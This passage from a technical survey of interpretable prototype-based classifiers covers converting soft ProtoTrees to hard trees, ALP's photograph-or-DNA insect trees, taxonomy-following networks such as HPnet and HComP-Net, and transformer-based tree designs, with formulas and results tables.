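Nauta and colleagues conclude that a ProtoTree can safely be converted to a hard tree, so that one path explains each prediction. The conversion matters because showing a path next to a soft prediction is different from using only that path to make the prediction.

When a tree classifies by following only the greedy path, that path is the complete routing computation. Given the latent patches, nodes off the path cannot change the label. In the hummingbird example, greedy routing gives the wrong species, but the path shows where the mistake happened. The pictures at the nodes may still misrepresent what each node responds to.

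If the tree averages all its leaves, a displayed path is only a summary of the prediction. After the relabeling in the example, the soft tree predicts scarlet tanager with a probability of 0.55, and two leaves contribute to it. The greedy path accounts for 0.33 of that, while the most probable path leads to a different bird.

Predicting from the most probable path doesn't fully solve the problem, even though the label comes from one leaf. In the original example, suppose the weight for the long bill drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The hummingbird's path probability falls to 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315, so the prediction becomes the scarlet tanager, at 0.33. The explanation would now show a red chest and a black wing, although neither match has changed. The label changed because of the weaker bill match, which isn't on the displayed path.

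Greedy routing lowers the tree's accuracy on CUB by 0.13 percentage points, which seems a small loss for an explanation that includes all of the routing. It also loses information about uncertainty. The soft tree gives the hummingbird photograph a top probability of only 0.405, whereas the greedy tree ends at a leaf that assigns probability 1 to scarlet tanager. Showing the path probability of 0.33 next to the label would restore some of that information, and computing it requires only the nodes on the path. If the path probability times the leaf's top class probability is more than 0.5, the reader also knows that the soft tree would have given the same label. Unlike average fidelity, this checks agreement on an individual photograph.

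A single path makes one prediction easier to follow but doesn't simplify the tree as a whole. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, makes this point about soft trees in general, whose nodes often combine many input features. ProtoTree has an advantage here because each node compares the image with only one prototype.

### When hardening a tree loses accuracy

Some soft trees lose more than ProtoTree when converted to hard trees. Marton trained soft trees to control simulated systems, for example to balance a pole on a moving cart, and then converted them into simpler hard trees. The table compares their average rewards, where higher is better, with those of SYMPOL, Marton's method for training a hard tree directly.

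| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

Across the control tasks, the gap between the trained and the converted tree was 3.1 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where values above 0.8 usually count as large. For the unconverted soft trees, the corresponding gap between validation and test rewards was only 0.04.

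Hard routing may not be the only cause, because the conversion also changes the tests. Each node in these soft trees combines several measurements, such as the cart's position and speed, while each converted node tests only one. In control tasks, a wrong action also changes the situation in which the tree has to choose the next one, so one error can lead to more. Converting a ProtoTree, by contrast, keeps every prototype comparison and only rounds the branch weights to 0 or 1. The tree also classifies each photograph once, so an error does not affect the next input.

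*Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) raises the same difficulty. It compares models on seven clinical datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Soft trees of depth 3 had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for ordinary decision trees of the same depth. But the soft trees also combined features at each node, and logistic regression, which combines features without a tree, scored 0.88. Much of the soft trees' advantage may therefore come from combining features.

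One way to reduce the loss is to make the tree gradually harder during training. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, do this with trees that recommend when to repair a bridge. Their nodes compute a score z and turn it into a branch weight with a sigmoid function that has an adjustable temperature T:

branch weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

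For a score of 0.2, the weight is 0.55 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at T = 0.01. Gradient descent can barely adjust branches that are almost hard, so Moayyedi and Yang start training at a temperature such as 1 and lower it in stages. At the end, they replace each sigmoid with a yes-or-no split and each leaf's distribution with its most likely label.

Lowering the temperature only after training could change predictions. If the hummingbird tree used sigmoids with a temperature T, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 would raise the path probability of the scarlet tanager's leaf from 0.33 to 0.87, because sharpening favors the greedy path. If the temperature falls during training, training can still adjust the nodes to correct the error. Frosst and Hinton also included a temperature setting to avoid very soft decisions. ProtoTree has none, so it can sharpen its routing only by changing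 the distances between prototypes and latent patches.

*LILogic Net* (2025) makes a similar move from soft to hard choices in a network of logic gates rather than a decision tree. Each gate starts as a soft mixture of possible operations, which is then replaced by the most probable one. Replacing the mixtures early in training substantially changes the network's behavior, but by the end of training it lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

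Marton's SYMPOL removes the conversion step. It uses hard branches whenever the tree makes a prediction and substitutes a smooth function only when computing gradients, so people read the same tree that training optimized. Based on the rewards in the table, hard trees can match soft ones on several of these tasks, so the large losses come from the conversion rather than from hard trees themselves.

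### Using a hard path to avoid DNA tests

Hard routing can also determine which data someone needs to collect. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (Bahng, Donnelly et al., 2025) introduces the Abstention Learning ProtoTree (ALP), which identifies insects from photographs and DNA. Photographs are cheap, but genetic data is expensive and may require researchers to capture or kill the animal. A soft tree would need DNA for every insect, because each insect reaches every node with some weight. With hard routing, an insect needs a DNA test only if its path includes a node that uses DNA.

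During training, each ALP node has both an image prototype and a genetic prototype. A learned modality weight w, between 0 and 1, combines the two similarities:

node similarity = w × genetic similarity + (1 − w) × image similarity

If w is 0.3, a genetic similarity of 0.9 and an image similarity of 0.2 give a node similarity of 0.41. Training uses soft routing, with the node similarity as the weight of the right branch. An extra term in the objective is meant to push each modality weight towards 0 or 1. At the end of training, Bahng and colleagues round each weight to 0 or 1, so each node uses either the photograph or the DNA. At test time, the tree sends the insect right if the node similarity is above 0.5 and left otherwise.

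To decide which nodes should start as image nodes, the researchers train one ProtoTree on photographs alone and another on DNA alone. They route insects through the photograph tree with hard decisions and measure the accuracy at each leaf. If a leaf's accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold, all the nodes on its path start as image nodes. The remaining nodes start as genetic nodes, so genetic tests begin where photographs alone were unreliable. The researchers then freeze the photograph tree's weights and train the genetic part.

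The ALP experiments used BIOSCAN-1M, which contains photographs and DNA sequences of more than a million insect samples. Only about 84,000 samples have a species label, and the experiments used 41,660 of these, covering 516 species with at least ten samples each. All the trees had a depth of 10 and 1,024 leaves. Because some species are much more common than others, the results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each species.

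| Model | Balanced accuracy | Insects classified without DNA |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, photographs only | 67.59% | 100% |
| ProtoTree, DNA only | 87.50% | 0% |
| ALP, threshold 0.8 | 82.60% | 76.15% |
| ALP, threshold 0.6 | 78.14% | 84.73% |
| ProtoPNet, photographs only | 79.06% | 100% |
| ProtoPNet, DNA only | 98.16% | 0% |
| Two ProtoPNets combined (CAL) | 97.32% | 40.26% |

With a threshold of 0.8, ALP avoided about three quarters of the DNA tests. It was 4.9 points less accurate than the tree that always used DNA and 15 points more accurate than the tree that used only photographs. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 keeps more image nodes, which avoids more tests but reduces accuracy by another 4.5 points.

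Bahng and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective. Without the term for the modality weights, accuracy fell by less than a point and the share of avoided tests stayed the same, perhaps because the starting arrangement had already largely determined which nodes would use DNA. Removing a term that encourages the prototypes to respond differently from one another lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

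The accuracy of the same trees with soft routing isn't reported, so how much accuracy they lose with hard routing is unknown. Most of the similarities at the nodes are close to 0 or 1, which suggests that the loss is small. Hard routing therefore probably doesn't explain why the trees did so much worse than flat ProtoPNets on the same data.

That gap weakens the case for ALP. A flat ProtoPNet that used no DNA reached 79.06%, slightly more than ALP with a threshold of 0.6, which needed DNA for 15% of the insects. Bahng and colleagues' flat alternative, Conformal Abstention Learning (CAL), was much more accurate than either. It combines the class scores of an image ProtoPNet and a genetic ProtoPNet. Before any DNA test, CAL uses the photograph and errors measured on separate data to estimate how far the genetic scores could plausibly shift the result. It skips the test if even the worst plausible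 shift wouldn't change the winning species. At the setting in the table, CAL avoided 40% of the tests. A less cautious setting avoided 59%, with accuracy about half a point below that of the best version.

ALP still avoids more DNA tests than either of these CAL settings, and its rule for requesting them is easier to inspect. Before photographing any insects, an ecologist can see from the finished tree which combinations of visible features lead to a test, whereas CAL has to calculate separately for each insect whether to request one.

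## Prototype networks that follow a class taxonomy

An ecologist can read a trained ALP tree but cannot choose how it groups the insects. A taxonomy network instead uses groups that biologists have already defined, such as orders, families and genera, and learns prototypes for each choice among them.

### How HPnet classifies an image

HPnet (Hase et al., 2019) starts like ProtoPNet, with a convolutional network (VGG-16) that computes latent patches, here vectors of 32 numbers. It has a separate prototype layer for every parent class in the taxonomy, including the root, rather than a single set of prototypes. Each layer works like a small ProtoPNet that classifies only among the children of one parent, with eight prototypes per child.

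For a photograph of a capuchin monkey, the root layer weighs animals against vehicles and other broad classes. The animal layer weighs primates against other animals, and the primate layer weighs capuchins against orangutans and gibbons. The chain rule of probability combines the three results:

P(capuchin) = P(animal) × P(primate | animal) × P(capuchin | primate)

For illustration, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to "animal", 0.90 to "primate" given "animal", and 0.80 to "capuchin" given "primate". The overall probability is then 0.684 for "capuchin", 0.855 for "primate" and 0.95 for "animal", so a user who needs more certainty can stop at a broader class. Hase and colleagues give the example of someone who can't tell a pistol from an assault rifle but can respond sensibly knowing only that the object is a gun.

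HPnet computes this product for every path and picks the class whose path has the highest product. Each class has only one leaf, so its probability comes entirely from the layers on its own path, unlike in a soft ProtoTree. The capuchin's three layers therefore account for all of its 0.684 probability, but they don't show why the rival classes scored lower.

In HPnet, prototypes below the root matter only if the parent class is likely. For example, one ambulance prototype responds to lettering, or perhaps to any dark lines on a light background, and it also matches photographs of assault rifles and wine bottles. In a flat classifier, that match would raise the ambulance score of a wine bottle. HPnet uses the prototype only to separate ambulances from pickups and sports cars, so a wine bottle that the root layer recognizes as an everyday object is unlikely to be classified as an ambulance.

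### Training one layer per parent

The training objective has four terms for each parent class: the cross-entropy loss, a cluster cost, a separation cost and a penalty on the final weights. The two costs use the distances between latent patches z and prototypes p:

cluster cost = Σ min ‖z − p‖², for prototypes of the photograph's own child class

separation cost = −Σ min ‖z − p‖², for prototypes of the other child classes

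Each sum covers the photographs that belong under the parent, and each minimum covers the prototypes and all latent patches. The two terms are ProtoPNet's pull and push terms, applied to one set of siblings at a time. An ambulance photograph trains the root layer with the label "vehicle" and the vehicle layer with the label "ambulance", but it doesn't train the primate layer.

At the root, pickups and sports cars belong to the same class, so the separation cost doesn't penalize a prototype that matches both, as the push term in flat ProtoPNet would. One of the trained vehicle prototypes responds to wheels, and its five closest matches in the test set include wheels from both types of car.

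The cross-entropy terms add up to the ordinary loss for the final label, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. For the capuchin, the three layers contribute 0.051, 0.105 and 0.223, which sum to −ln 0.684 = 0.380, apart from rounding. Every five epochs, training projects each prototype onto the nearest latent patch from its child class. For a root prototype of the class "vehicle", that patch can come from any kind of vehicle.

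### Results on 15 ImageNet classes

Hase and colleagues trained HPnet on 15 ImageNet classes and held out another 15 to test how it handles unfamiliar objects. Because a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have been trained on the unfamiliar classes, they trained their VGG-16 networks from scratch and used the most accurate one as the starting point for the prototype models. The table shows averages over five models of each type.

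| Model | Exact class, familiar classes | Broad class, familiar classes | Broad class, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 without prototypes | 82.19% | 92.83% | 62.31% |
| Flat prototype model | 81.60% | 92.56% | 60.17% |
| HPnet | 82.61% | 93.57% | 62.16% |

The appendix gives different figures for the flat model (80.67%, 91.79% and 60.58%), so HPnet's lead in exact accuracy is either 1.0 or 1.9 points. The 95% confidence intervals, ±0.44 for HPnet and ±0.78 for the flat model, overlap slightly if the lead is 1.0 points but not if it is 1.9. Either way, the taxonomy didn't lower accuracy in this test. Prototypes may have lowered it slightly, since the VGG-16 that supplied the starting weights reached 84.93%.

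For the unseen classes, a prediction is correct if it names the right broad class, such as "vehicle" for a tractor. HPnet and the flat models, which have no taxonomy, both did far better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time. Hase and colleagues calculated a flat model's probability of "vehicle" by adding up its probabilities for ambulance, pickup and sports car. HPnet's advantage is that it has prototypes for "vehicle" itself and can show which of them matched.

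### Recognizing a new kind of vehicle

A network can classify a tractor as a vehicle without detecting that it is a new kind of vehicle. The vehicle layer divides all its probability among the three vehicle classes in the training data, so one of them always scores highest. Hase and colleagues therefore added a novelty detector to each parent class. The detector uses the model's class scores to estimate the probability that the object belongs to none of the known child classes.

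They illustrate this with a forklift, which was not among the training classes:

1. The root layer finds that a wheel prototype matches best. The four best-matching prototypes supply 74% of the total score for "vehicle", which gets a probability of 0.999.
2. The detector for vehicles gives a probability of 0.76 that this isn't an ambulance, a pickup or a sports car.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.76 for "novel vehicle", the highest probability of any answer.

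Most forklifts are harder to classify correctly as novel vehicles. The model recognized only 61% of forklifts as vehicles, and its detector was 69% accurate at telling familiar vehicles from new ones. If the two steps succeeded independently at those rates, only about 42% of forklifts would be classified as novel vehicles.

A high probability at the root is also weak evidence that the classification is correct. In another example, the model labels a revolver as an everyday object with a probability of 0.992, and it recognized only 53% of revolvers as weapons. A developer can start looking for the cause by examining the matched prototypes.

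Averaged over all parent classes, the best detectors were about 74% accurate on data that was half familiar and half new. They were supervised, learning from examples of both. The vehicle detector, for instance, trained on three of the four new vehicles (cabs, forklifts, tractors and mountain bikes) and had to recognize the fourth as new. A simpler method, which flagged an object as new whenever its highest class probability was low, was only 52% accurate. A user would therefore need examples of some unfamiliar classes to detect others.

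### Over-specific prototypes

The wheel prototype fits vehicles in general, but HPnet's objective doesn't require a prototype to fit its whole class. The cluster cost requires only that each photograph be close to one prototype of its class. If the class covers several species, each species can have a different prototype.

*What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the cat family. Suppose the family's only members in the dataset are lions and bobcats, and the network learns one prototype for the lion's mane and another for the bobcat's spotted back. Every lion matches the first prototype and every bobcat the second, so together they recognize all the cats, but neither shows a feature that lions and bobcats share. Both prototypes are over-specific, meaning they fit only one or a few of the classes below their node, and they belong at the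 leaves for lion and bobcat.

Over-specific prototypes make the explanation misleading, even when they don't lower accuracy on familiar species. A reader who sees a mane as the evidence for "cat" would conclude that cats have manes. These prototypes could also fail on a new species, such as a puma, which has neither a mane nor a spotted back.

Manogaran and colleagues (ICLR 2025) wanted to find traits that related species inherited from a common ancestor. Their model, HComP-Net, uses the tree of life as its taxonomy and is designed to learn prototypes that every species on one branch shares and that species on the sibling branches lack.

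### How HComP-Net encourages shared prototypes

Like HPnet, HComP-Net has one set of prototypes per parent class, with ten prototypes for each child class. It uses a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-tiny, and a finer grid of 26 by 26 latent patches. At each patch, a softmax over the parent class's prototypes turns their similarities to the patch into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. g, a prototype's score for the whole photograph, is its highest score at any patch.

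Each child class is connected only to its own prototypes, with no negative weights, so a match can raise a child's score but never directly lower it. The missing mane can't count as evidence for a bobcat here, though it could in ProtoTree. Manogaran and colleagues chose this design because they were looking for traits that species share, which an absent feature doesn't show.

HComP-Net also uses two losses from PIP-Net, a flat prototype model from 2023. The first trains the network to assign corresponding patches in two randomly altered versions of each photograph to the same prototype. The second requires each prototype to respond somewhere in the mini-batch, which prevents the trivial solution in which one prototype matches everything.

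The over-specificity loss extends the second requirement to every species below the child class. Let s be the sum of a prototype's scores over all photographs of one species in the mini-batch. The penalty for that species is:

penalty = −ln tanh(s)

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty is large when s is close to 0 and almost disappears once s exceeds 2 or 3. The loss adds the penalties for all species below the child and averages the totals over the node's prototypes.

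The next table compares the mane prototype with one for whiskers, using invented scores and one photograph of each species. Its last column is the over-specificity score, which multiplies the prototype's highest scores for each species and puts a minus sign in front:

over-specificity score = −(highest g for species 1 × highest g for species 2 × …)

The score ranges from −1, for a prototype that fits every species perfectly, to 0, for a prototype that completely misses at least one species.

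| Prototype | Score for lion | Score for bobcat | Total penalty | Over-specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.30 + 3.91 = 4.21 | −0.019 |
| Whiskers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 + 0.41 = 0.74 | −0.72 |

Nearly all of the mane's penalty comes from the bobcat, so training pushes the prototype towards something that bobcats have too.

Whiskers still don't distinguish cats if the sibling branch contains dogs, which also have them. The discriminative loss penalizes such shared traits. For each species on the other branches, it adds the prototype's highest score in the mini-batch, again averaged over the node's prototypes. If the highest wolf score for the whisker prototype is 0.7, that prototype's total rises by 0.7. A prototype therefore does well on both losses only if it fits all the cats and none of the dogs.

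### Setting aside prototypes that fit too few species

Some branches contain such different species that no small visible part is common to all of them. HComP-Net therefore learns a mask value M for each prototype, close to either 1 (shared) or 0 (over-specific). The mask's loss for one prototype is:

mask loss = 2 × M × over-specificity score + 0.5 × M

For the whisker prototype, M = 1 gives a loss of 2 × (−0.72) + 0.5 = −0.94. This is lower than the loss of 0 for M = 0, so the mask marks the prototype as shared. For the mane prototype, M = 1 gives a loss of +0.46, which is higher than 0, so the mask marks it as over-specific. The gradient stops at the mask and doesn't change the prototypes.

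The weights of 2 and 0.5 in this formula fix the threshold between the two outcomes at 0.25, although Manogaran and colleagues describe it as learned. M = 1 lowers the loss only if the product of the species' scores is above that threshold, which is a stricter test for larger groups. A prototype that scores 0.9 for every species passes with 13 species (0.9¹³ = 0.254) but fails with 14 (0.9¹⁴ = 0.229).

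In one real example, a node above three gull species has a prototype that seems to show long legs. This fits Heermann's gull and the western gull but not the red-legged kittiwake, whose legs are short, and the mask marks the prototype as over-specific. Another prototype at the same node shows a white crown, which all three species have.

The mask only labels prototypes, and the masked ones still contribute to the prediction, so HComP-Net can classify birds at a node where it found no shared trait. But an explanation that leaves out the masked prototypes would be incomplete, since they may have contributed much of the winning class's score.

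### Results on 190 bird species

Manogaran and colleagues tested HComP-Net on the 190 CUB species that appear in a published evolutionary tree of birds. The tree has 184 internal nodes, and reaching a species takes between 3 and 25 decisions. The model has ten prototypes for every child class, or about 3,700 in total, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000 for 200 species. The researchers removed the backgrounds from the photographs so that no prototype could represent a habitat.

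| Model | Follows the taxonomy | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny without prototypes | No | 84.23% |
| PIP-Net | No | 83.38% |
| ProtoPNet | No | 75.80% |
| HComP-Net | Yes | 70.01% |
| HPnet | Yes | 36.18% |

HPnet matched its flat counterpart on 15 easily distinguished classes, but on the birds it scored almost 40 points below ProtoPNet. HComP-Net made up most of that difference but still scored 13 points below PIP-Net.

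The researchers also measured part purity using the body parts marked in CUB. For each prototype, they took the ten best-matching photographs of every species below its class and checked which parts fell within a small square around the match. If the eye appears in five of ten squares for one species and seven of ten for another, the eye's score is the lower of the two, 0.5. The prototype's purity is the highest score of any part. A prototype that lands on the head in one species and on the wing in another therefore scores lower.

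HPnet's prototypes had an average purity of 0.14, compared with 0.77 for HComP-Net. The 0.77 figure excludes the 16.5% of prototypes that HComP-Net's mask marked as over-specific. Including them gives 0.72, which is the fairer comparison because HPnet has no mask. The masked prototypes averaged 0.29, so the mask seems to pick out the inconsistent ones.

It is less clear which of HComP-Net's changes improved purity. Manogaran and colleagues credit the loss that compares two versions of each photograph, but purity was still 0.53 after they removed the two losses borrowed from PIP-Net. Without the over-specificity loss, it was 0.68. With a finer grid, HPnet's purity stayed at 0.14 and its accuracy fell to 20.68%.

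Manogaran and colleagues also left four bird species out of training and tested whether the models placed photographs of them correctly down to the last node above the species. HComP-Net placed 53%, 53%, 97% and 70% of the photographs correctly, and HPnet 11%, 10%, 49% and 45%. Four species are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't include a flat model. Manogaran and colleagues reasoned that only a hierarchical model can compute the probability of a path through the tree, but Hase and colleagues had already obtained predictions for broader categories from flat models by adding up class probabilities. The same method could have shown whether PIP-Net, a flat model, places new birds just as well.

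### What the accuracy gap means

Manogaran and colleagues state that they mainly wanted to find evolutionary traits, not achieve high accuracy. A flat model can recognize a species by any feature that works, including one that none of its relatives has. Near the root of the tree, HComP-Net has to use features that related species share, which may be faint or missing. Lower accuracy on this harder task doesn't make HComP-Net's prototypes less useful to a biologist.

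The strength of the over-specificity loss shows how far the two aims conflict:

| Weight of the over-specificity loss | Accuracy | Prototypes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.32% | 21.42% |
| 0.05 | 70.01% | 16.53% |
| 0.1 | 70.97% | 11.31% |
| 0.5 | 68.23% | 4.20% |
| 2.0 | 53.16% | 0.55% |

A small weight improves accuracy considerably, so training the network to find shared traits can help classification. A large weight forces the network to find traits common to very different species, and accuracy drops 17 points from its level at the paper's setting.

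The taxonomy alone can't explain the accuracy gap to PIP-Net. When Manogaran and colleagues removed the two borrowed losses but kept the same tree, accuracy rose to 81.62%, even though errors can still multiply along the tree's long paths. PIP-Net uses both losses without a taxonomy and reaches 83.38%. The taxonomy and the losses each reduce accuracy only slightly on their own, and most of the gap appears when one model combines them.

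Accuracy still matters for finding traits. If a node often sends birds down the wrong branch, its prototypes probably don't show a feature that separates the two groups. A biologist interested in one branch would want the accuracy at that node, since the overall figure of 70% doesn't show where the errors occur.

The trait descriptions also come from people, not from the model. For the western grebe, HComP-Net highlights the neck, the area around the eye and finally the bill at successive levels. Manogaran and colleagues suggest that these regions show the grebes' neck length, the red and black pattern around the eye, and the bill that distinguishes the western from the horned grebe. They present such findings as hypotheses, partly because a trait that seems exclusive to one branch among 190 species might also appear in other branches of a larger tree.

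### Ancestry and appearance

Closely related species in a taxonomy based on ancestry don't always look alike. Distant relatives can also come to resemble each other when they live in similar ways, which biologists call convergent evolution.

*Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (Sun, 2026) gives evidence on how often ancestry and appearance agree. Sun trained an image network on more than 10,000 bird species without giving it any information about their relationships, then grouped the species by the similarity of the weights it learned for them. Many families and orders reappeared. The grouping had 391 branches in which more than 85% of the species belonged to one family, but 474 species sat in a branch dominated by another family. Tinamous, which are related to ostriches, were placed among chickens and other landfowl, and swifts were placed next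 to swallows.

Sun also compared the learned weights with an evolutionary tree of 198 bird species, using a statistic called K. A value of 1 means that related species are as similar as they would be if their traits had drifted randomly along the tree. K was 0.415, higher than in any of 999 random rearrangements of the species but well below 1. The weights therefore partly follow ancestry, but much of their variation does not.

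Convergent evolution does little harm in HComP-Net if the similar species separate early in the tree. The discriminative loss at a node covers only the species below that node. A prototype that distinguishes swifts from hummingbirds, their close relatives, can match swallows without penalty, because swallows took another branch higher up. The difficulty arises at that higher node, where a prototype has to fit both swifts and hummingbirds while excluding swallows, so it can't rely on the long, narrow wings that swifts share with swallows.

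Manogaran and colleagues do not see such a node as a reason to change the taxonomy. They want traits inherited from a shared ancestor and deliberately avoid convergent ones, so for their purpose, finding nothing at the node is better than regrouping the birds by appearance. Someone who only wants easily recognizable categories might prefer a taxonomy that groups swifts with swallows.

Very broad classes pose a similar problem even when ancestry and appearance agree. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a two-level classifier that uses named concepts, such as "has fur", instead of example patches. They included classes like "dog" but left out "animal", because properties such as being alive or breathing are vague or invisible in a photograph. HPnet has an "animal" class and assigned familiar objects to the right broad class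 93.57% of the time. But it could have done this with over-specific prototypes, one for each kind of animal, so the result doesn't prove that animals share a visible part.

### Taxonomies as distances between prototypes

A taxonomy can also influence a classifier without adding any decisions. *Leveraging Class Hierarchies with Metric-Guided Prototype Learning* (Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu, 2020) gives each class one prototype, a learned vector that represents the whole class rather than any particular photograph. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. An extra term in the training loss makes the distances between prototypes roughly proportional to the number of steps between their classes in the taxonomy. Sibling classes are only two steps apart, so their prototypes lie much closer together than those of distant classes such as tiger and sofa.

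Following a class taxonomy mainly makes a prototype network's mistakes less serious. Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu counted the steps in the taxonomy between the predicted and the correct class and averaged them over all test images. Compared with an ordinary classifier, their method reduced this average by 9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and by 14% on 1,010 species from iNaturalist. It also made slightly fewer errors overall. They note, though, that sibling classes in a taxonomy don't always look alike.

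Euclidean space can't reproduce the distances in a large tree exactly, because the number of branches grows faster than the space to hold them. Hyperbolic space has more room far from its center. Grossmann and Flo, in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, compared the two geometries in 150 training runs on 81,446 paintings in 27 styles. Hyperbolic prototypes were substantially better at preserving which styles are nearest neighbors. Neither method gives a reader a path of part comparisons to follow.

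### Learning the taxonomy from unlabeled images

If a ready-made taxonomy doesn't match what the images show, a network can try to find its own. *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery* (Wang, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) does this without using class labels during training. Its prototypes are the centers of clusters of whole images, not patches from single photographs.

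The method starts with a complete binary tree of depth 10, which has 2,047 nodes, including 1,024 leaves. Each node is a cluster, described by a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. Training adjusts the leaves and a blending weight α at each branch, and the parents follow from their children:

parent mean = α × left mean + (1 − α) × right mean

The parent's variance is the average of the children's variances, weighted in the same proportions, plus a term for the spread between their means. For example, with α = 0.5, two one-dimensional children with means of 0 and 4 and variances of 1 each produce a parent with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Parents are therefore broader categories that cover both children.

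An encoder network turns each image into a short vector, and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. The objective rewards good reconstructions, vectors close to their clusters, and even use of all the clusters. For photographs, Wang and colleagues add a term that keeps the vector stable when they crop or otherwise alter the image.

The researchers use labels only after training, to record how often each class occurs in each cluster. To classify a new image, they average these class frequencies over all 2,047 clusters, weighted by the probability that the image belongs to each. Clusters near the top of the tree can therefore contribute directly to the prediction, which isn't limited to a single path.

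The main comparison is with TreeVAE, an earlier method that also learns a tree of clusters. CIFAR-20 uses the same photographs as CIFAR-100 but groups them into 20 broader classes.

| Dataset | TreeVAE accuracy | Deep Taxonomic Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.98% | 67.97% |
| CIFAR-20 | 21.82% | 40.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.98% | 26.36% |

Wang and colleagues reused the CIFAR-20 tree for CIFAR-100 and only recorded the finer labels, whereas they retrained TreeVAE with 100 leaves. One learned tree can thus serve several sets of classes. The accuracies don't compare the trees alone, because TreeVAE had only ten leaves for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, while the new method could attach a mixture of labels to each of 2,047 clusters.

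On handwritten digits, the new method was more accurate (94.8% against 90.2%) but worse at keeping images of the same digit together in the tree, with a purity of 76.6% against 87.9%. The low-level clusters reflected handwriting styles, and some grouped 4s with similar-looking 9s.

The encoder limits these results more than the tree does. When Wang and colleagues replaced the original images with features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, accuracy rose to 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 88.7% on CIFAR-100. The best competing method on the same features reached 99.5% and 89.6%, but it had to be given the number of classes in advance.

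The learned groups are based on appearance, sometimes in ways a person wouldn't choose. One branch separates distant, deer-like silhouettes from close-up photographs of ridden horses. Another contains mostly red and white cars but also ostriches, apparently because of their silhouettes. Someone has to inspect the groups to name them. The complete binary tree also assumes that the data divides fairly evenly at every level, and Wang and colleagues warn that the taxonomy could be worse for datasets in which a few similar classes dominate.

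## Later designs for transformers, time series and whole-example prototypes

ProtoTree and HComP-Net take latent patches from convolutional networks and compare them with learned vectors. Later designs changed the network, the kind of data or what serves as a prototype. Several gained accuracy by letting the predicted label depend on information that bypasses the tree's comparisons.

### ViT-NeT: a prototype tree on a vision transformer

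A vision transformer also computes one vector per image location, but its attention layers let each vector include information from other locations. *ViT-NeT* (Kim, Ko and Nam, 2022) uses these vectors as the latent patches for a binary tree. Its backbone, Swin-B, computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread.

Each node has one prototype and applies ProtoPNet's similarity formula to the closest latent patch. It then caps the result at 1 to get a branch weight:

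right weight = min(1, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)))

left weight = 1 − right weight

Squared distances of 4, 1 and 0.1 give right weights of 0.22, 0.69 and 1. The cap takes effect at a squared distance of about 0.58, where ProtoTree's formula would give a right weight of only 0.47. Any closer match sends the image entirely to the right, so routing at a node can be hard even during training. Within that range, small changes to the prototype don't affect the weight, so the weight provides no gradient to bring the prototype closer.

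ViT-NeT also transforms all the latent patches with a learned module on the way from a node to each child, whereas ProtoTree gives every node the same patches. A node three levels below the root works with patches that three modules have altered in turn, and two sibling nodes work with different versions of the same photograph. A node's test therefore depends on the modules above it as well as on its prototype.

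Unlike ProtoTree's fixed leaves, a ViT-NeT leaf computes new class scores for each image. It adds a score based on the transformed patches to one based directly on the backbone's output, which bypasses the tree. For example, if the patches give the scarlet tanager 1 point and the cardinal 2, and the backbone's output gives them 4 and 1, the totals are 5 and 3, ignoring a normalization step. The leaf then favors the tanager even though the features from its path favored the cardinal.

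The prediction is still an average over all leaves, weighted by path probability. But two photographs with identical branch weights at every node can now get different labels, which is impossible in ProtoTree. The path shows how the tree routed the photograph but omits much of what determined the predicted species.

### ViTree: a single path without prototypes

Lao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ViTree*, objected both to averaging over leaves and to prototypes. Their model uses the same backbone and a binary tree of depth 6, and it classifies a photograph as follows:

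1. The transformer computes a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. The whole-image vector starts at the root.
2. Each child node scores all the patches, given its parent's vector, and picks the one with the highest score.
3. The child combines this patch with its parent's vector to produce a new vector.
4. When all 64 leaves have their vectors, another layer scores the leaves and keeps only the best one, which yields the tree's prediction.

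ViTree's patches come from the photograph being classified, and no node compares them with a training example, so ViTree has no prototypes in ProtoTree's sense. The explanation marks up to six places in the photograph, such as a wing or an eye, but doesn't show what they resemble. Lao and colleagues consider such patches more direct than prototypes, which they describe as smoothed over many training images, though that description doesn't fit ProtoTree's projected prototypes.

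The model computes every branch and chooses only once, among the finished leaves, so the displayed path isn't a sequence of routing decisions. If a leaf elsewhere in the tree scores higher, its path can replace the whole displayed path, much as with ProtoTree's most probable path. The final prediction also blends the tree's answer with the backbone's, in a learned ratio.

Lao and colleagues compared several ways of using the leaves on CUB:

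| Leaves used | How the leaves get their weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | Learned scores (ViTree) | 92.03% |
| All | Learned scores | 91.40% |
| One | Path probabilities | 91.73% |
| All | Path probabilities | 91.52% |
| All | Equal weights | 91.57% |

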